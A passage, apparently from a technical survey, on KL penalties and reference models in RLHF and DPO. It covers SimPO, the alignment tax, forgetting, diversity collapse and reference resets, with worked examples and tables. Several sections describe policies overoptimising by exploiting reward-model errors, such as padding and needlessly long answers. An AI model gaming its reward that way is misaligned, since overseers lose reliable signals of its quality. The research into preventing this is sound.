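Even that benefit is uncertain. Çağatan and Akgün (2025) report in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* that they could not reproduce the finding that χPO maintains its performance over several passes. They give no details of the attempt, so the reason for the disagreement is unclear.

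### Choosing β and the reference

DPO's own results in the table show that β and training length have to be chosen together. Reducing β tenfold lowered the win rate after one pass by 41 points, and continuing for four passes at the standard β lowered it by 18 points. The 2024 experiments by Rafailov and colleagues show that a suitable β also depends on model size, and that smaller models need a tighter constraint.

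The derivation of DPO works with any reference model that gives every response some probability. The original DPO paper recommends the SFT model that generated the responses in the preference data. Developers who use a public dataset often don't have that model, so Rafailov and colleagues suggest training a substitute to imitate the preferred responses, which they say reduces the mismatch between the reference and the source of the data.

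The coverage results suggest why it matters whether the reference model generated the data. When it did, responses that are common under the reference are likely to appear in the comparisons, so closeness to the reference is a rough guide to closeness to the data. With an unrelated reference, a policy could stay close to the reference and still produce mostly responses that no labeller had compared.

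### Losses without a reference

Some methods drop the reference altogether, which also saves the cost of running a second model. Simple preference optimisation (SimPO), introduced by Meng, Xia and Chen in 2024, uses the policy's average log-probability per token as the implicit reward. With $|y|$ as the number of tokens in a response, the loss is

$$L_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\Big)$$

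The constant γ is the margin by which the preferred response should lead. Suppose the preferred response has 100 tokens with an average log-probability of −1.0, and the rejected one has 50 tokens with an average of −1.2. With β at 2 and γ at 1, the preferred response leads by 2 × 0.2 = 0.4, which is 0.6 short of the margin, so training continues to push the two apart. Without dividing by length, the preferred response would have a much lower log-probability than the rejected one, at −100 against −60, only because it is longer.

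Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), which Hong, Lee and Thorne introduced in the same year, replaces DPO's probability ratios with ratios of odds, where the odds of an event with probability $p$ are $p/(1-p)$. It combines imitation and preference learning in a single stage, so it has no earlier SFT model to use as an anchor. Laidlaw and colleagues use the same abbreviation for an unrelated method that penalises divergence between occupancy measures and does depend on a reference.

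Çağatan and Akgün derive SimPO in the same way as DPO, building on an observation by Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024). They start with an objective that rewards entropy instead of penalising KL divergence. The optimal policy is then proportional to $\exp(r/\alpha)$, where α is the weight on entropy, with no reference term. Setting α to $\beta/|y|$ and adding the margin gives SimPO. In effect, the method replaces the SFT model with a reference that assigns every string the same probability.

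That should be a poor anchor, because an entropy bonus alone produced gibberish in the experiment by Ziegler and colleagues. SimPO still performs well, and Çağatan and Akgün suggest that its margin partly replaces the reference. In DPO, the reference effectively sets a separate margin for each pair, equal to the log of the ratio between its probabilities for the two responses. When Çağatan and Akgün tracked this quantity while training a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model with DPO, its average over each batch stayed within a narrow range, so a constant might be a reasonable substitute. However, batch averages can hide large differences between pairs, and SimPO's constant margin cannot adjust to those.

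Their own tests of SimPO on the Reddit data show that it is sensitive to the learning rate. At $10^{-6}$, which is known to work well for DPO, the same Pythia model overoptimised with every margin they tried, from 0 to 2, and more so with larger margins. At a fifth of that learning rate, SimPO performed much better. Slower updates limit how far the policy can move, so the lower learning rate partly replaced the anchor.

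They conclude that in offline training a reference model is neither necessary nor sufficient to prevent overoptimisation. Their SimPO results support the claim that it isn't necessary, at least when developers choose the learning rate carefully, and DPO's collapse at low β supports the claim that it isn't sufficient.

### The same objective in online training

Dropping the reference model was much riskier when the policy learned from its own responses. Çağatan and Akgün trained Pythia models with RLOO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each response's reward with the average for other responses to the same prompt. They replaced the KL penalty with an entropy bonus divided by length, as in SimPO. GPT-4o-mini judged the summaries against human-written ones.

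A policy with 1 billion parameters, trained at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, overoptimised at every strength of the entropy bonus. Well-tuned runs with a KL penalty won about 50–55% of comparisons, while the SFT model won 30–35%. Reducing the learning rate tenfold made training without a reference more stable and gave reasonably good results. But a run with no entropy bonus also won about 50%, so the bonus did not explain the improvement.

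The 2.8-billion-parameter model did worse. None of its runs without a reference beat the SFT model, even at a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-8}$. Training with a KL penalty still worked well at a learning rate twenty times higher, over the same number of steps. Entropy tended to rise in the runs that overoptimised, so rewarding entropy may have made the problem worse. Tightening PPO's clip from 0.2 to 0.0001 did not stop the policy from overoptimising.

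This is some of the clearest evidence that an anchor helps in online training, because the runs without a reference failed even with much smaller updates. However, it covers only one task and two small models, and the KL penalty did not reliably prevent overoptimisation. Two KL-penalised runs differed only in the coefficient, yet one reached a high win rate and the other overoptimised.

The difference between offline and online training probably arises because SimPO learns only from the responses in its dataset. SimPO can still shift probability to unseen responses, but it never rewards the model for doing so, whereas online training does whenever those responses exploit the reward model's errors.

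## Does anchoring preserve capabilities and variety?

A policy can earn more reward without exploiting errors in the reward and still lose something the SFT model had. It may get worse at tasks unlike its training prompts, or keep its skills but answer each prompt in nearly the same way every time. It may also solve typical problems more reliably on the first attempt but lose the unusual approaches that would have solved a hard problem within a hundred attempts. Evidence that an anchor prevents one of these losses is only weak evidence that it prevents the others.

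### InstructGPT's losses on public benchmarks

When Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT, its scores fell on several public tests of language skills. They called this loss of performance from alignment an "alignment tax", and wanted to avoid it because it gives developers a reason to prefer models that are more capable but less aligned. The table shows scores for the models with 175 billion parameters. SQuADv2 and DROP test reading comprehension, and DROP questions also require counting or arithmetic. A few-shot prompt includes some worked examples, while a zero-shot prompt includes none.

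| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO with KL penalty | PPO with KL penalty and pretraining updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, few-shot | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, few-shot | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English, few-shot | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| DROP, zero-shot | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |

The few-shot scores fell sharply during PPO despite the penalty. On zero-shot DROP, most of the loss was already present in the SFT model, and anchoring to an SFT model cannot restore a skill that supervised fine-tuning has removed. The comparison between SFT and PPO is slightly inexact because the PPO runs started from a separate SFT model, trained for fewer epochs and with 10% pretraining data mixed in.

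The researchers' remedy was to add a third term to the objective:

$$\gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{pretraining text}}\big[\log \pi(x)\big]$$

This term rewards the policy for predicting ordinary text well. With γ at 27.8, it recovered most of the lost few-shot performance, and labellers liked models trained with it about as much as those trained without it. It also doubled the training time.

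Ouyang and colleagues then tested whether a stronger KL penalty could replace the pretraining term. They trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model without that term and raised β as far as 2.0, a hundred times its default value. The reference in these runs was the original GPT-3 model, so the penalty pulled the policy towards the model whose scores they wanted to recover. The scores on DROP and SQuADv2 still did not fully recover, and the reward fell considerably. Anchoring to the model that PPO started from gave similar results.

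This is probably because the penalty applied only to responses to customers' requests, while the pretraining updates covered a much wider range of text.

Although the penalty did not preserve the benchmark scores, a small penalty improved human ratings. In a further test with the pretraining updates included, ratings were best with β at about 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at 0 and at 2.

### Averaging the weights

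Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, compared many ways to reduce the loss of a model's existing abilities during RLHF. In their main experiments, they repeatedly had a 3-billion-parameter model generate several answers to each prompt, then trained it to imitate the answer with the highest reward. As the reward rose, the model got steadily worse at translation and reading comprehension. It improved at common-sense question answering at first, then got worse.

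The researchers tried stopping early, penalising changes to the parameters, restricting which changes were possible, and penalising changes in the model's output probabilities. Each method reduced the tax but also reduced the reward. The best trade-off usually came from model averaging, which combines the parameters from before and after RLHF:

$$\theta_{\text{avg}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{SFT}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{RLHF}}$$

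With α at 0.5, for example, every parameter is halfway between its two values. Lin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion when they compared averaging with a KL penalty in PPO. The penalty can reduce the alignment tax, but averaging loses less reward for the same reduction. Averaging also takes less compute to tune, because a developer can try many values of α after a single training run, whereas each value of β needs its own run.

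Averaging still uses the SFT model as a kind of anchor. It moves the parameters directly back towards that model, so it affects behaviour on every prompt, including prompts not used in RLHF.

A refined version, which gives different network layers different values of α, improved Zephyr-7B-β, an open chat model trained with DPO. The model's win rate against GPT-4 rose from 8.1% to 9.3%, and its reading score from 37.5 to 38.9. These gains are small, but a penalty that holds the policy back would normally lower the win rate.

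Lin and colleagues also tested replaying pretraining data, a method similar to the InstructGPT remedy. They mixed in four times as much pretraining text as RLHF data, but replay beat averaging only on reading comprehension. The replayed text was about 0.03% of the original pretraining data, so it may have included too few examples of many skills.

### Why reinforcement learning forgets less than imitation

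Two studies from 2025 found that reinforcement learning can preserve skills well without any anchor. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) trained dozens of versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model by imitation and dozens by GRPO, on mathematics, science questions or software tool use. The GRPO runs used a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. The study then tested every version on six unrelated benchmarks. Imitation improved the new skill but weakened old ones, most severely in mathematics. With reinforcement learning, scores on the six benchmarks barely changed.

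To find out what determines forgetting, the researchers used a network small enough to train hundreds of times. They first trained it to recognise items of clothing and to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. For an even digit, any even label counted as correct. They then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothing.

Forgetting closely followed the KL divergence between the original and trained networks, measured on the digits alone. A curve based on this divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. The size of the parameter change accounted for 34% to 58%, depending on how it was measured. In the language-model experiments, the divergence accounted for 71%.

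The divergence that predicted forgetting best was $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, the usual penalty with its two distributions swapped. The usual direction did almost as well in the small network, at 93%.

Shenfeld and colleagues also explain why reinforcement learning stays close to the original model. Suppose a model answers a problem wrongly 50% of the time, correctly by method X 40% of the time and correctly by method Y 10% of the time. Reinforcement learning can reward only answers the model produces. If it removes the wrong answers and keeps the correct ones in proportion, the model uses X 80% of the time and Y 20% of the time. Its divergence from the original is then 0.69 nats, the smallest possible for a policy that is always correct. If the model instead imitates a teacher who always uses Y, it becomes equally accurate but ends up 2.30 nats from the original.

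They prove that training with such rewards converges to the closest fully correct policy, but the proof covers only a family of policies with mathematical properties that neural networks generally lack.

In this idealised case, an explicit anchor adds very little. As β approaches zero, the optimum of the penalised objective approaches the 80–20 split that training without a penalty reaches. Raising β to 0.5 reduces the divergence to 0.33 nats but leaves 12% of the answers wrong.

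### Correlation and a test of the penalty

A strong correlation between drift and forgetting does not prove that penalising drift prevents forgetting, because longer training or a higher learning rate could increase both. Shenfeld and colleagues calculated which labels would make the small network fully accurate with the least divergence, and trained it to imitate those labels. It forgot even less than with reinforcement learning, which partly rules out that explanation and shows that choosing a closer target reduced forgetting. But a KL penalty can also reduce drift by preventing the model from learning the new task, and the language-model experiments did not include such a penalty.

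Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, did test the penalty. They trained Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on one of three tasks: following precise instructions (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU), or combining numbers to reach a target (Countdown). They measured the average drop in accuracy on the other tasks and on separate tests of mathematics and safety. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B in percentage points, where a negative drop is an improvement.

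| Training task | Imitation: gain | Imitation: drop elsewhere | GRPO: gain | GRPO: drop elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

These GRPO runs used a β of 0.05. When the researchers repeated them with β set to zero, which removes the penalty, the balance between gains and losses was similar for every model and task except the Llama models trained on IFEval. They conclude that the penalty is not the main reason reinforcement learning causes less forgetting.

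That conclusion is sound, but an anchor may still help preserve skills. On most of these tasks, models trained with GRPO lost almost no skill with or without the penalty, so the penalty had little loss to prevent. For Llama-3.1-8B, GRPO caused a noticeable drop only on IFEval, which was also the task where the penalty seemed to matter. One exception does not establish a pattern, but it suggests that future tests should use tasks on which training without the penalty clearly lowers performance.

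Chen and colleagues attribute the retention to training on the model's own current output. Imitating correct answers from the original model still caused severe forgetting, but imitating answers generated afresh at the start of each pass through the data caused little or none. Shenfeld and colleagues reached a similar view. In their science experiment, a simple method that trained the model to imitate its own correct answers preserved skills about as well as GRPO, while SimPO, which uses fixed examples, caused about as much forgetting as ordinary imitation.

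The two groups disagree about how well divergence predicts forgetting. Chen and colleagues measured the same divergence as Shenfeld and colleagues but found a correlation of only 0.52 with the drop in other skills. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate its own original answers, and it lost 14 points on other skills at a divergence of 3.0 when trained on MMLU, but only 3 points at a divergence of 25 when trained on IFEval. Combining results from different tasks may have weakened the correlation, but a developer choosing a safe level of drift would face the same variation between tasks.

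InstructGPT's lower benchmark scores also show that training on a model's own output does not always protect its skills, since PPO trains this way. In a simulation by Chen and colleagues, reinforcement learning began to cause forgetting once the new behaviour was far enough from anything the model already did. This may explain InstructGPT's lower scores, because learning to satisfy labellers on customers' requests may be a larger change than learning to solve number puzzles. Some of the lost points may instead reflect a change in the style of its answers, since tests such as SQuADv2 compare the model's wording with a short reference answer. Shenfeld and colleagues caution that a formatting mismatch can look like a lost ability in benchmark scores.

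### Variety among responses

A model can keep its skills and still become repetitive. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared SFT and RLHF models on summarisation and instruction following. The RLHF models performed better on unfamiliar kinds of input, but their responses to any one prompt were much less varied.

The RLHF models had a KL penalty, so the researchers varied its coefficient, β, to see whether a stronger anchor would restore the lost variety. Performance fell as β rose, as expected, but so did the variety of outputs for each prompt. The formula for the optimum does not easily explain this, because it implies that a large enough β must bring back the SFT model and all its variety. The decline therefore cannot continue indefinitely, and it probably reflects how training proceeds at the settings they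 tried. Raising β within a practical range may not increase variety.

One theoretical argument that a KL penalty preserves variety is weaker than it seems. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the reference gives every response some probability, so does the optimal policy under the penalty, and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse. The proof is correct, but it does not rule out a policy that gives one response 99.999% of the probability and shares the rest among all the others.

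### When the best policy is itself narrow

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2025), GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues argue the opposite. They claim that with commonly used settings, the policy that maximises the penalised objective concentrates on few responses. If so, even perfect training would produce a repetitive model.

Suppose a mathematics problem has two correct solutions, one algebraic and one geometric. The reference model produces the algebraic solution 9% of the time, the geometric one 1% of the time, and a wrong answer the remaining 90%. The reward is 1 for either solution and 0 for a wrong answer. The table gives the optimal policy for this reward and for one where the geometric solution scores only 0.9, perhaps because of a small length deduction. The last two rows use the swapped divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$.

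| Reward for geometry | Divergence | β | Algebra | Geometry | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Usual | 0.05 | 90% | 10% | almost 0% |
| 0.9 | Usual | 0.05 | 98.5% | 1.5% | almost 0% |
| 0.9 | Usual | 0.01 | 99.9995% | 0.0005% | almost 0% |
| 0.9 | Swapped | 0.05 | 95.0% | 0.5% | 4.5% |
| 0.9 | Swapped | 0.01 | 99.0% | 0.1% | 0.9% |

If both solutions earn the same reward, algebra stays nine times as common as geometry at any β, so a solution that was rare among the correct ones stays rare among them. When algebra's reward is higher by 0.1, the usual penalty multiplies the imbalance by $\exp(0.1/\beta)$, which is about 7 when β is 0.05 and about 22,000 when it is 0.01.

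The outcome depends on the coefficient β, but no value of β in this example gives both high accuracy and an even balance between the two methods. At β = 1, for instance, the deduction would multiply the imbalance by only 1.1, but the policy would be wrong more than three-quarters of the time.

The choice of divergence also matters, but which one preserves more variety depends on β. Researchers often describe the swapped divergence as the one that preserves variety, because it becomes infinite if the policy abandons anything the reference produces. At β = 0.01, it keeps geometry about 200 times as common as the usual penalty does. At β = 0.05, it leaves geometry rarer than the usual penalty does, and much of what it preserves is wrong answers. GX-Chen and colleagues likewise conclude that the direction of the divergence matters less than the strength of the penalty and the size of the rewards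 compared with the reference's probabilities.

They propose adjusting the rewards instead. In this example, where correct answers earn equal rewards and β is 0.05, adding 0.05 × ln 9 (about 0.11) to the reward for geometry would make the two methods equally common.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also traces the loss of variety to the reward term. On this account, the KL penalty only counteracts the reward's effect, so developers have to tune it carefully. The paper proposes dividing each outcome's reward by that outcome's current probability, which makes rare successes count for more. Developers can then use the anchor only to keep the policy near the reference.

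Some evidence suggests that the anchor can preserve variety when rewards are equal. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* describes a small simulation with 100 possible actions, where two separate groups of actions earned the same reward. GRPO kept using both groups at every β above zero. This agrees with the first row of the table, but rewards from a learned reward model are almost never exactly equal.

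### Many attempts at the same problem

Some uses of a model depend on its best attempt. A program can generate a hundred proofs, for instance, and keep any that passes a checker. Researchers measure this ability with pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

Pass@k can fall while single-attempt accuracy rises. Suppose training raises the success rate on one problem from 30% to 90% but lowers it on a harder one from 5% to 0.1%. Average single-attempt accuracy rises from 17.5% to 45%. With 64 attempts, however, the chance of solving the harder problem at least once falls from 96% to 6%, so average pass@64 falls from 98% to 53%.

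If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the optimal policy under a KL penalty raises the probability of every correct response on every problem, so pass@k cannot fall for any $k$. A decline must therefore come from imperfect training. A network uses the same parameters for all problems, so learning a standard method for easy ones can displace the unusual method that a hard one needs. If every attempt sampled for the hard problem fails, GRPO gets no reward signal from it to correct this.

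The KL penalty still acts on such a problem because it does not depend on the reward, but its effect is weak. When the success rate falls from 5% to 0.1%, with the policy otherwise unchanged, the divergence from the reference is only 0.046 nats. With β at 0.05, that subtracts about 0.002 from the objective, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer elsewhere. The swapped divergence is 0.148 nats for the same change and grows without limit as the success rate approaches zero.

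*The Choice of Divergence* (2025), a paper on training with verifiable rewards, argues for choosing a different divergence for this reason. It says that the usual KL penalty narrows the policy further, and that training without a penalty leaves the model's existing knowledge unprotected. Its method, which penalises the swapped divergence or a related measure, improved both single-attempt accuracy and pass@k on mathematics and database queries. In the two-solution example, the swapped divergence helped only at the smaller β, so developers would still need to tune the coefficient.

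A larger experiment in the self-distillation paper shows that an anchor does not guarantee variety. The researchers trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to find paths through a graph, with routes passing through different categories, such as birds or fruits. Every training method included a KL penalty. With self-distillation, in which the model learns from a copy of itself that has seen a correct answer, first-attempt accuracy was good, but further attempts solved few additional problems. When the researchers removed links from some of the routes, so that the models had to find an alternative, the self-distilled models solved none of the problems.

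GRPO with the same kind of anchor gained much more from repeated attempts, but it still used relatively few categories. Rewarding attempts that took a different approach from the others at the same problem substantially increased the number of categories used.

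## Should the reference stay fixed?

A frozen reference limits good changes as well as bad ones. At any fixed β, the optimal policy makes a higher-scoring response more common by only a limited amount, however long training continues. If the response really is better, the anchor then prevents further improvement.

*Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in a long training run at NVIDIA. The team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model for about 16,000 GPU hours on mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles, using verifiable rewards. They say the KL term can come to dominate the loss, so the policy changes less and less. When they simply extended the first stage of training, the model's scores on Codeforces programming problems dropped sharply.

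Their remedy is a reference reset, which they also used in a recipe called ProRL. The training program copies a recent version of the policy into the reference, so the measured drift falls to about zero. It also restarts the optimiser, clearing the running averages of past gradients that set the size of each update. After a reset, with the other settings unchanged, validation scores started to improve again. The researchers repeated the reset when progress stalled or scores fell.

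The recovery does not prove that the old reference was the obstacle, because restarting the optimiser might have been enough. The penalty was also tiny, with β at 0.0001, and it used the k3 estimator in the loss. At this β, k3's pull on responses that have become more common than under the reference is always below 0.0001, while the rewards, after scaling within each group, are typically around 1. The penalty could therefore dominate only through outputs that had become thousands of times rarer than under the reference, where k3's pull has no upper limit. If that happened, correcting the gradient might have worked as well as moving the reference.

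### Other ways to move the anchor

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, apply the idea to DPO and call the result trust region DPO (TR-DPO). A hard update replaces the reference with the current policy every τ steps. A soft update mixes a share α of the policy's parameters into the reference after every step:

$$\theta_{\text{ref}} \leftarrow \alpha\,\theta + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{ref}}$$

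DPO's gradient updates weaken as the policy learns each pair, and a hard update of the reference restores them to their initial strength. Gorbatovski and colleagues suspect that without this reset, training can get stuck in a phase where preferred responses lose probability to responses outside the data. When they repeated Rafailov and colleagues' test on a small recurrent network, DPO again moved probability to unseen sequences, while TR-DPO moved it to the preferred sequence.

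*EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) uses a similar average, called an exponential moving average, as the anchor in reinforcement learning. For a small difference $\delta$ between the two models' parameters, the KL divergence is approximately

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} F\, \delta$$

where the matrix $F$ measures how sensitive the policy's probabilities are to its parameters. The penalty's pull is therefore proportional to the gap between the parameters. With a frozen reference, the gap keeps growing as the policy moves. With an average that keeps 99% of its old value at each step, a steadily moving policy stays about 100 steps ahead, so the pull levels off. The penalty then limits the speed of change, much as PPO's clip does, instead of the total distance. The method also introduces a new KL estimator, so its gains in mathematics do not show how much the moving anchor contributed.

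Weight averaged rewarded policies (WARP) also anchors each policy to a moving average of its own weights. It then merges several separately trained policies and moves the result partway back towards the initial model before the next round. Moving back restores some of the restraint lost by letting the anchor move.

In *Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset*, Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues (2023) reset the policy instead of changing the reference. Their method periodically replaces the policy with a moving average of its weights, then restarts the average from the initial model. This repeatedly pulls the policy back towards its starting point. They report that the method achieves higher reward with less drift, without changing the training objective.

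Developers can also penalise drift from two models at once. He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, argue that ordinary PPO confines the policy to the overlap between two regions, one near the SFT model and one near the current policy. As training moves the current policy away from the SFT model, the overlap shrinks. Their objective replaces the two separate restraints with a weighted sum:

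$$\beta\big[\rho\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) + (1-\rho)\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_t)\big]$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the SFT model, $\pi_t$ is the current policy and $\rho$ is the share of the penalty measured against the SFT model. The sum is equivalent to a single penalty towards a reference proportional to $\pi_0^{\rho}\,\pi_t^{1-\rho}$, which lies between the two models.

### Where repeated resets lead

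Suppose that each round of training reaches its exact optimum before the reset. The first round gives

$$\pi_1 \propto \pi_0 \exp(r/\beta)$$

The second round uses $\pi_1$ as its reference, so

$$\pi_2 \propto \pi_1 \exp(r/\beta) \propto \pi_0 \exp(2r/\beta)$$

Each further round multiplies by the same factor. After $i$ rounds,

$$\pi_i \propto \pi_0 \exp\!\Big(\frac{i\,r}{\beta}\Big) = \pi_0 \exp\!\Big(\frac{r}{\beta/i}\Big)$$

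This is the optimum of a single round from the original model with a coefficient of $\beta/i$. So if each round reaches its exact optimum, resetting the reference has the same effect as choosing a weaker penalty, but takes longer. The table shows this for the earlier three-response example, where C exploits an error in the reward model, with $\beta = 2$ in every round.

| Round | A | B | C | KL from this round's reference (nats) | KL from the SFT model (nats) | Expected true reward |
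|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.1% | 15.2% | 0.7% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.12 |
| 2 | 73.5% | 22.0% | 4.5% | 0.07 | 0.20 | 1.04 |
| 3 | 51.5% | 25.4% | 23.1% | 0.23 | 1.21 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 19.5% | 15.9% | 64.6% | 0.40 | 3.96 | −1.43 |

The policy moves no more than 0.40 nats from its reference in any round, and the four steps add up to only 0.72 nats, yet it ends 3.96 nats from the SFT model. A developer who watched only the penalty would see little sign of this drift.

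The same algebra can give the result of further rounds without running them. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024) computes the optimum at $\beta/\lambda$ from the optimum at $\beta$ by multiplying each response's probability under the SFT model by $(\pi_1/\pi_0)^{\lambda}$ and rescaling. With $\lambda = 2$, this calculation produces the second row of the table from the first.

The double penalty behaves differently. If each round reaches its optimum and the reward stays the same, the policy after many rounds approaches

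$$\pi_\infty \propto \pi_0 \exp\!\Big(\frac{r}{\rho\,\beta}\Big)$$

With ρ at 0.1, this is the optimum for a frozen anchor with a tenth of the coefficient. Any positive ρ therefore limits total drift, but setting it to zero removes the limit, as repeated resets do. This is only a rough guide to He and colleagues' actual training, which rescales the rewards in every batch.

### A test on Reddit summaries

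Ackermann and colleagues used the Reddit summarisation task to test whether resets do more than weaken the penalty. An 8-billion-parameter gold model labelled the preferences and judged the results. They trained four policies with a variant of GRPO and reset the reference every 200 steps, regardless of progress. The table shows how often each policy's summaries beat those in the dataset.

| Model | SFT | DPO | TR-DPO | GRPO, fixed reference | GRPO with resets |
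|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 45.9% | 45.5% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.0% | 66.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 48.5% | 49.7% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 71.6% | 73.4% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resetting the reference raised the win rate by 8 to 16 points for three of the models but made no difference for Qwen 1.5B. Pythia 1B with resets did better than the larger Pythia model with a fixed reference.

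A weaker fixed penalty did not produce the same gain. For Pythia 1B, the researchers tried six fixed values of β from 0.03 to 0.08, and none matched the results with resets. They also compared a run that had resets and a β of 0.3 with a run that had a fixed reference and a β of 0.06. After 1,200 steps the proxy rewards were similar, as the derivation predicts, but the gold score was much higher with resets. (By then the first run had completed six rounds, which strictly corresponds to a fixed β of 0.05, but that value was also among the six.)

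In a third comparison, the researchers kept the original reference and lowered the coefficient to β/i in round $i$, so that every round had the same theoretical optimum as with resets. This worked better than a constant β but not as well as resets. They suggest that a reset keeps the policy near the good region it has just found, whereas lowering β does not.

### Are flatter optima the reason?

Ackermann and colleagues attribute the gain to the shape of the proxy reward. As in their work on gradient regularisation, they argue that its narrow peaks are often errors. In a Pythia 1B run, the size of the gradient jumped after each reset, then fell once the reward levelled off. As it fell, random changes to the parameters lowered the reward less, and the proxy agreed better with the gold model on the policy's current summaries. On this account, each round ends in a flatter region of the reward,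 where the reward model is more accurate, and the next round starts from there.

On this account, longer rounds should help, because the gradient keeps shrinking after the reward has stopped rising. As expected, in runs of 1,500 steps, more steps between resets generally gave a better gold score for the same drift, though they took more compute.

The results on AlpacaFarm's general instructions fit less well. With early stopping, resets beat a fixed reference by 0.5 points for the smallest Qwen model, but lost by 0.5 and 3.6 points for the two larger ones. The researchers also repeated the whole pipeline for the middle size, including reward-model training. Resets beat the fixed reference by 3.9 points with the most accurate of the three reward models, but lost by 0.5 and 2.8 points with the others. If resets mainly protected against reward-model errors, they should have helped most when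 the reward model was weak. However, early stopping may have ended some runs before the resets could take effect.

Another possible explanation is the way the researchers implemented the penalty. The $\beta/i$ result holds for the usual divergence, but they put TRL's standard estimate in the loss. If this gives k3's gradient, training penalises the swapped divergence, and resets are no longer equivalent to a smaller β. In the three-response example, one round with the swapped penalty at β = 1 gives C 74% of the probability, while five rounds at β = 5 give it 34%. The two divergences are nearly equal when the policy stays close to the reference, so many small rounds come closer to the result of the intended penalty, which would give C only 4.5%. This is probably only part of the explanation, because resets also lower the proxy reward considerably in this example, whereas the proxy rewards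 in the experiment were similar.

DPO has no separate reward model with peaks to exploit, so if flatness explains the benefit, moving the reference should not help DPO much. In the table above, TR-DPO's win rates differ from DPO's by −1.4 to +1.8 points, which is consistent with this explanation. However, Ackermann and colleagues offer it only as speculation about a result they already had.

Gorbatovski and colleagues found much larger gains. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, hard updates raised DPO's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 18.2% to 27.7%, and soft updates raised IPO's from 14.4% to 29.5%. A flatter reward model cannot explain these gains, since neither method trains a reward model. The gains might come from reviving fading updates, but that would not explain why the same change had so little effect in Ackermann and colleagues' experiment.

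The size of the gains is uncertain, because the baseline scores came from an earlier paper and the update settings were the best of several tried on the same benchmark. On Reddit summaries, the advantage was smaller and less consistent. With GPT-4 as judge, hard updates beat DPO by 49.4% to 41.0% on a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, with the rest tied, but lost by 45.6% to 42.0% on a 12-billion-parameter one. Flatter optima may therefore explain some of the benefit of resets in reinforcement learning, but they do not explain every case where a moving reference helps.

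### What a reset accepts

A reset makes the current policy the new reference, including any flaws it has learned. In the earlier example, where padding has a lead of 0.11 points and β is 0.05, the first round raises padding from 10% of answers to 50%, and a frozen anchor would hold it there. With resets, the second round raises it to 90% and the third to about 99%, although the policy never moves more than about 0.5 nats from the reference in any one round.

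Resets also make such a flaw harder to remove. Suppose developers notice the padding after the first round and correct the reward, so that padded answers no longer have an advantage. With the original SFT model as the reference, further training would bring padding back towards 10%, but after a reset the penalty favours keeping it at 50%.

He and colleagues measured this risk most clearly. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model to give helpful answers and varied ρ, which sets how much of their double penalty refers to the SFT model. As they reduced ρ, performance improved and responses grew longer. At zero, responses became needlessly long, and 8% lacked the token that marks the end of an answer.

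The policy could still improve with some weight kept on the SFT model. On the same task, a version of PPO with both KL penalties and the usual clip beat the SFT model in 90.4% of comparisons, against 80.9% for ordinary PPO. He and colleagues' main method, which turns the objective into weighted imitation of the policy's own responses, averaged 92.4% across three tasks, against 85.2% for GRPO. That result is weaker evidence about the anchor, because the training method changed too.

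Updating the reference too often can also do harm. On a dialogue dataset, Gorbatovski and colleagues' 2.8-billion-parameter model lost to ordinary DPO by 51.0% to 29.6% with a hard update every 64 steps, but won by 42.8% to 34.6% with one every 1,024 steps. With the Llama models, intervals shorter than 16 steps made training unstable. A soft update with a share of 0.6 at every step keeps the reference only a step or two behind the policy, yet it beat DPO by 42.4% to 32.4%. The results must therefore depend on more than how closely the reference follows the policy.

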